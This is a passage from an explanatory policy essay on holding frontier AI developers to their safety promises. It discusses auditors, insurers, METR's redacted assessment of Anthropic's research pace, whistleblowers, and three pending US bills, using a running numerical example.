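The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have put a government office in charge of licensing the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Losing a licence for missing a breach would penalise an auditor much as repaying the fee would. The draft would also have shielded the auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That protection makes it easier to recruit auditors for a risky new job, but it removes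 one way to penalise them for missing a breach.

METR takes no payment for its reviews of AI companies, though it accepts access and free use of their models. This protects its judgement better than charging a fee would, but METR still depends on companies inviting it to review them.

### Insurers as monitors

Insurers have their own money at stake because they pay when a company they monitor causes an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether this makes companies more careful. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Insurance on its own makes a company less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Insurers counter this by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, making them bear part of each loss, and refusing to pay if they broke the terms. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if these measures more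 than make up for the loss of care.

In the running example, an insurer that paid all damages for a fixed premium would cut the developer's gain per unit of effort from 8 to 2. If the insurer could observe the safety work and lowered the premium by 6 for each unit, the gain would return to 8, the same as under liability alone. Insurance can help more when the developer could not pay for a disaster itself. The developer in that position, which chose an effort of 3, would choose 6 if the law required it to buy full cover and its premium fell by 4 per unit. Any reduction of more than 1 per unit would raise its effort.

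Trout sees the greatest potential for insurance in catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers already put some pressure on companies over faulty products. The article therefore recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes. Ideally, one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover, and developers could not meet the requirement with an insurer they alone own.

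Trout's critics point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that helped companies comply superficially and hide information. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut. Members of a mutual would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to monitor each other. But a mutual with a handful of members and almost no past claims would have to set its premiums largely by guesswork. It would also charge only for losses up to the policy limit, so its premiums would not reflect a disaster costing trillions.

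Insurers have a reason to monitor a developer only if someone can sue it, so a law that shields a developer from claims over catastrophes also removes a reason for insurers to inspect its work.

### What a monitor gets to see

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up is a good test of how much a willing company will disclose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

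Their main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Access mattered because some of the models behind the estimate were unreleased. From public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that the index had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

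METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI below the threshold of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it did not show how close to the threshold the company thought the speed-up was.

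The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether METR's findings depended on it. After Anthropic made heavy redactions, METR published its overall conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms stop a company from editing in secret, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust. For instance, METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress, but thezvi points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak argument, but METR can because it has seen both versions. Anthropic also gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

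Anthropic's worry that the evidence could help rivals go faster is a reason to keep it from the public but not from a regulator. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments receive everything, including details of current and planned training runs, while other developers and independent experts receive only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would get its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would reward openness without changing liability. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories of information overlap, since a better way of aligning a model may also make it more capable.

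METR used staff numbers and computing records to measure the pace of research. An authority would need the same kinds of data to see whether a developer's safety effort fell after it received credit. Eleven weeks of access on similar terms before the credit, and again after it, would provide better evidence than any published framework.

### Staff who report problems

Employees can see things that inspectors usually miss, such as whether anyone reads the weekend alerts. Suppose an inspector catches 20% of breaches. If five employees know about a breach and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of detection rises to 53%, and the penalty needed when liability is halved falls from 40 to about 15.

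Employees are less likely to report risks if they expect to lose their jobs for it. California's safety law protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they report them. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and rules on internal reporting channels, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The draft Great American AI Act also had a section on whistleblowers.

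Whistleblower laws typically cover illegal conduct or serious danger. An employee who reports that the company quietly dropped a voluntary promise may not be protected unless the authority has made the promise a condition of the credit and the law covers reports about it. Crowding out is harder still to report, because a developer that cuts its effort to exactly what it promised has broken no rule. Many employees also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason to stay quiet.

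### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI: a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December; and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, released by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. None of them gives developers credit for promises. Jacobs said that under the SAFE AI Act safety would never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The proposals differ in what an authority could see and do.

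| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the developer | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| How an authority could stop a model | An emergency order | By refusing approval for release | By blocking release, or through an emergency order |
| Limits on the speed of development | None | None | A regulator could require them |

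Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The department could then suspend the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a fuller finding. The suspension would lapse unless the department made a new finding, so the developer would benefit if the department did nothing.

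Under the bill, an auditor would also confirm each year that a large developer follows its own framework, and a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Only the verifier could catch a framework that promises too little. But in the July version, a framework is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected harm of $50 billion would pass, even if another $1 billion of safety work could cut the expected harm to $10 billion.

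Fines under the July version run up to $1 million per violation per day. If the authority caught one breach in five, a single fine at the maximum rate would have to run for 30 days to deter the developer that would lose $6 million by installing a promised security system. If the developer had instead promised to delay a release, and a month's delay cost it $500 million, the fine would have to run for 2,500 days, or almost seven years. Fines on this scale can secure audits and paperwork, but the authority needs the power to stop a release if it wants to secure delays.

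The MONITOR Act would provide that power by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act goes further, according to Hashim and colleagues, because evaluators would also test models before developers used them internally, and a regulator could limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

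In the running example, rules like these would increase the damages a developer avoids with each unit of safety work, so a smaller penalty would be enough to back any promise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues, in its comments on another federal framework, that liability without a blanket safe harbour would attach consequences to the other duties, but that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

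All three bills depend on having enough capacity to carry them out. The institute notes that a testing requirement constrains developers only as far as the testing agency can keep up with releases. It suggests that with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants the government to do the reviews, because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But his bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency could let models through without finishing its reviews. A critic of the FRONTIER Act also raises the staffing problem in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

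Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill in September and disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is the delay before most of its measures take effect. The power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers will have replaced their leading models several times by then.

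An authority also has to act on what a monitor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei would make some of the response automatic. It includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A waiting period is easy to define, but only someone inside the company could tell whether the developer was complying.

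### Would strict checking put developers off?

Developers might respond to strict checking by promising nothing. In the running example, this would do limited damage. Suppose the legislature offers to halve liability for an effort of 9, but requires an audit. The offer is worth 2.5 to the developer and the audit costs it 3, so it refuses and stays at an effort of 8 with full liability. Without any checking, it would have accepted the credit, promised 9 and done 5. Actual effort is therefore 3 units higher with the audit, even though the developer promises nothing.

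The objection is stronger when little else sustains a developer's safety effort. Anthropic credits its voluntary scaling policy with improving its safeguards, but if regulators had been able to fine it for every revision, it might have published a shorter policy or none at all. Regulators can avoid most of this problem by checking promises only when a developer seeks leniency for them, leaving other developers free to publish what they like.

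Strict penalties may also discourage developers from looking for their own failures, since what they find could be used against them. A lower fine for breaches that developers report themselves would help. With liability halved, a developer gains 8 from a breach, and hiding it costs 8 on average if the penalty is 40 and the chance of detection is one in five. Developers will keep quiet if the fine for a reported breach is above 8, but if it is below 8, they can profit by breaking the promise and confessing. The fine for a deliberate breach that the developer reports can therefore drop from 40 to 8, but no further. A full waiver makes more sense for faults that the developer discovers by accident and then fixes.

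Fixed audit costs weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million budget. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", which protect large companies from new rivals. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That support is consistent with the worry about moats, but also with OpenAI simply wanting its rivals audited too.

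The FRONTIER Act would scale its requirements to a developer's size. In the July version, only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit, and only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would need a verifier. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would mainly have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. The cost of checking would be proportional to a company's size, but not to the harm its models could do. According to the summary, the regulator could raise the thresholds, but no power to lower them is mentioned, so it could not easily respond if training a dangerous model became cheap.
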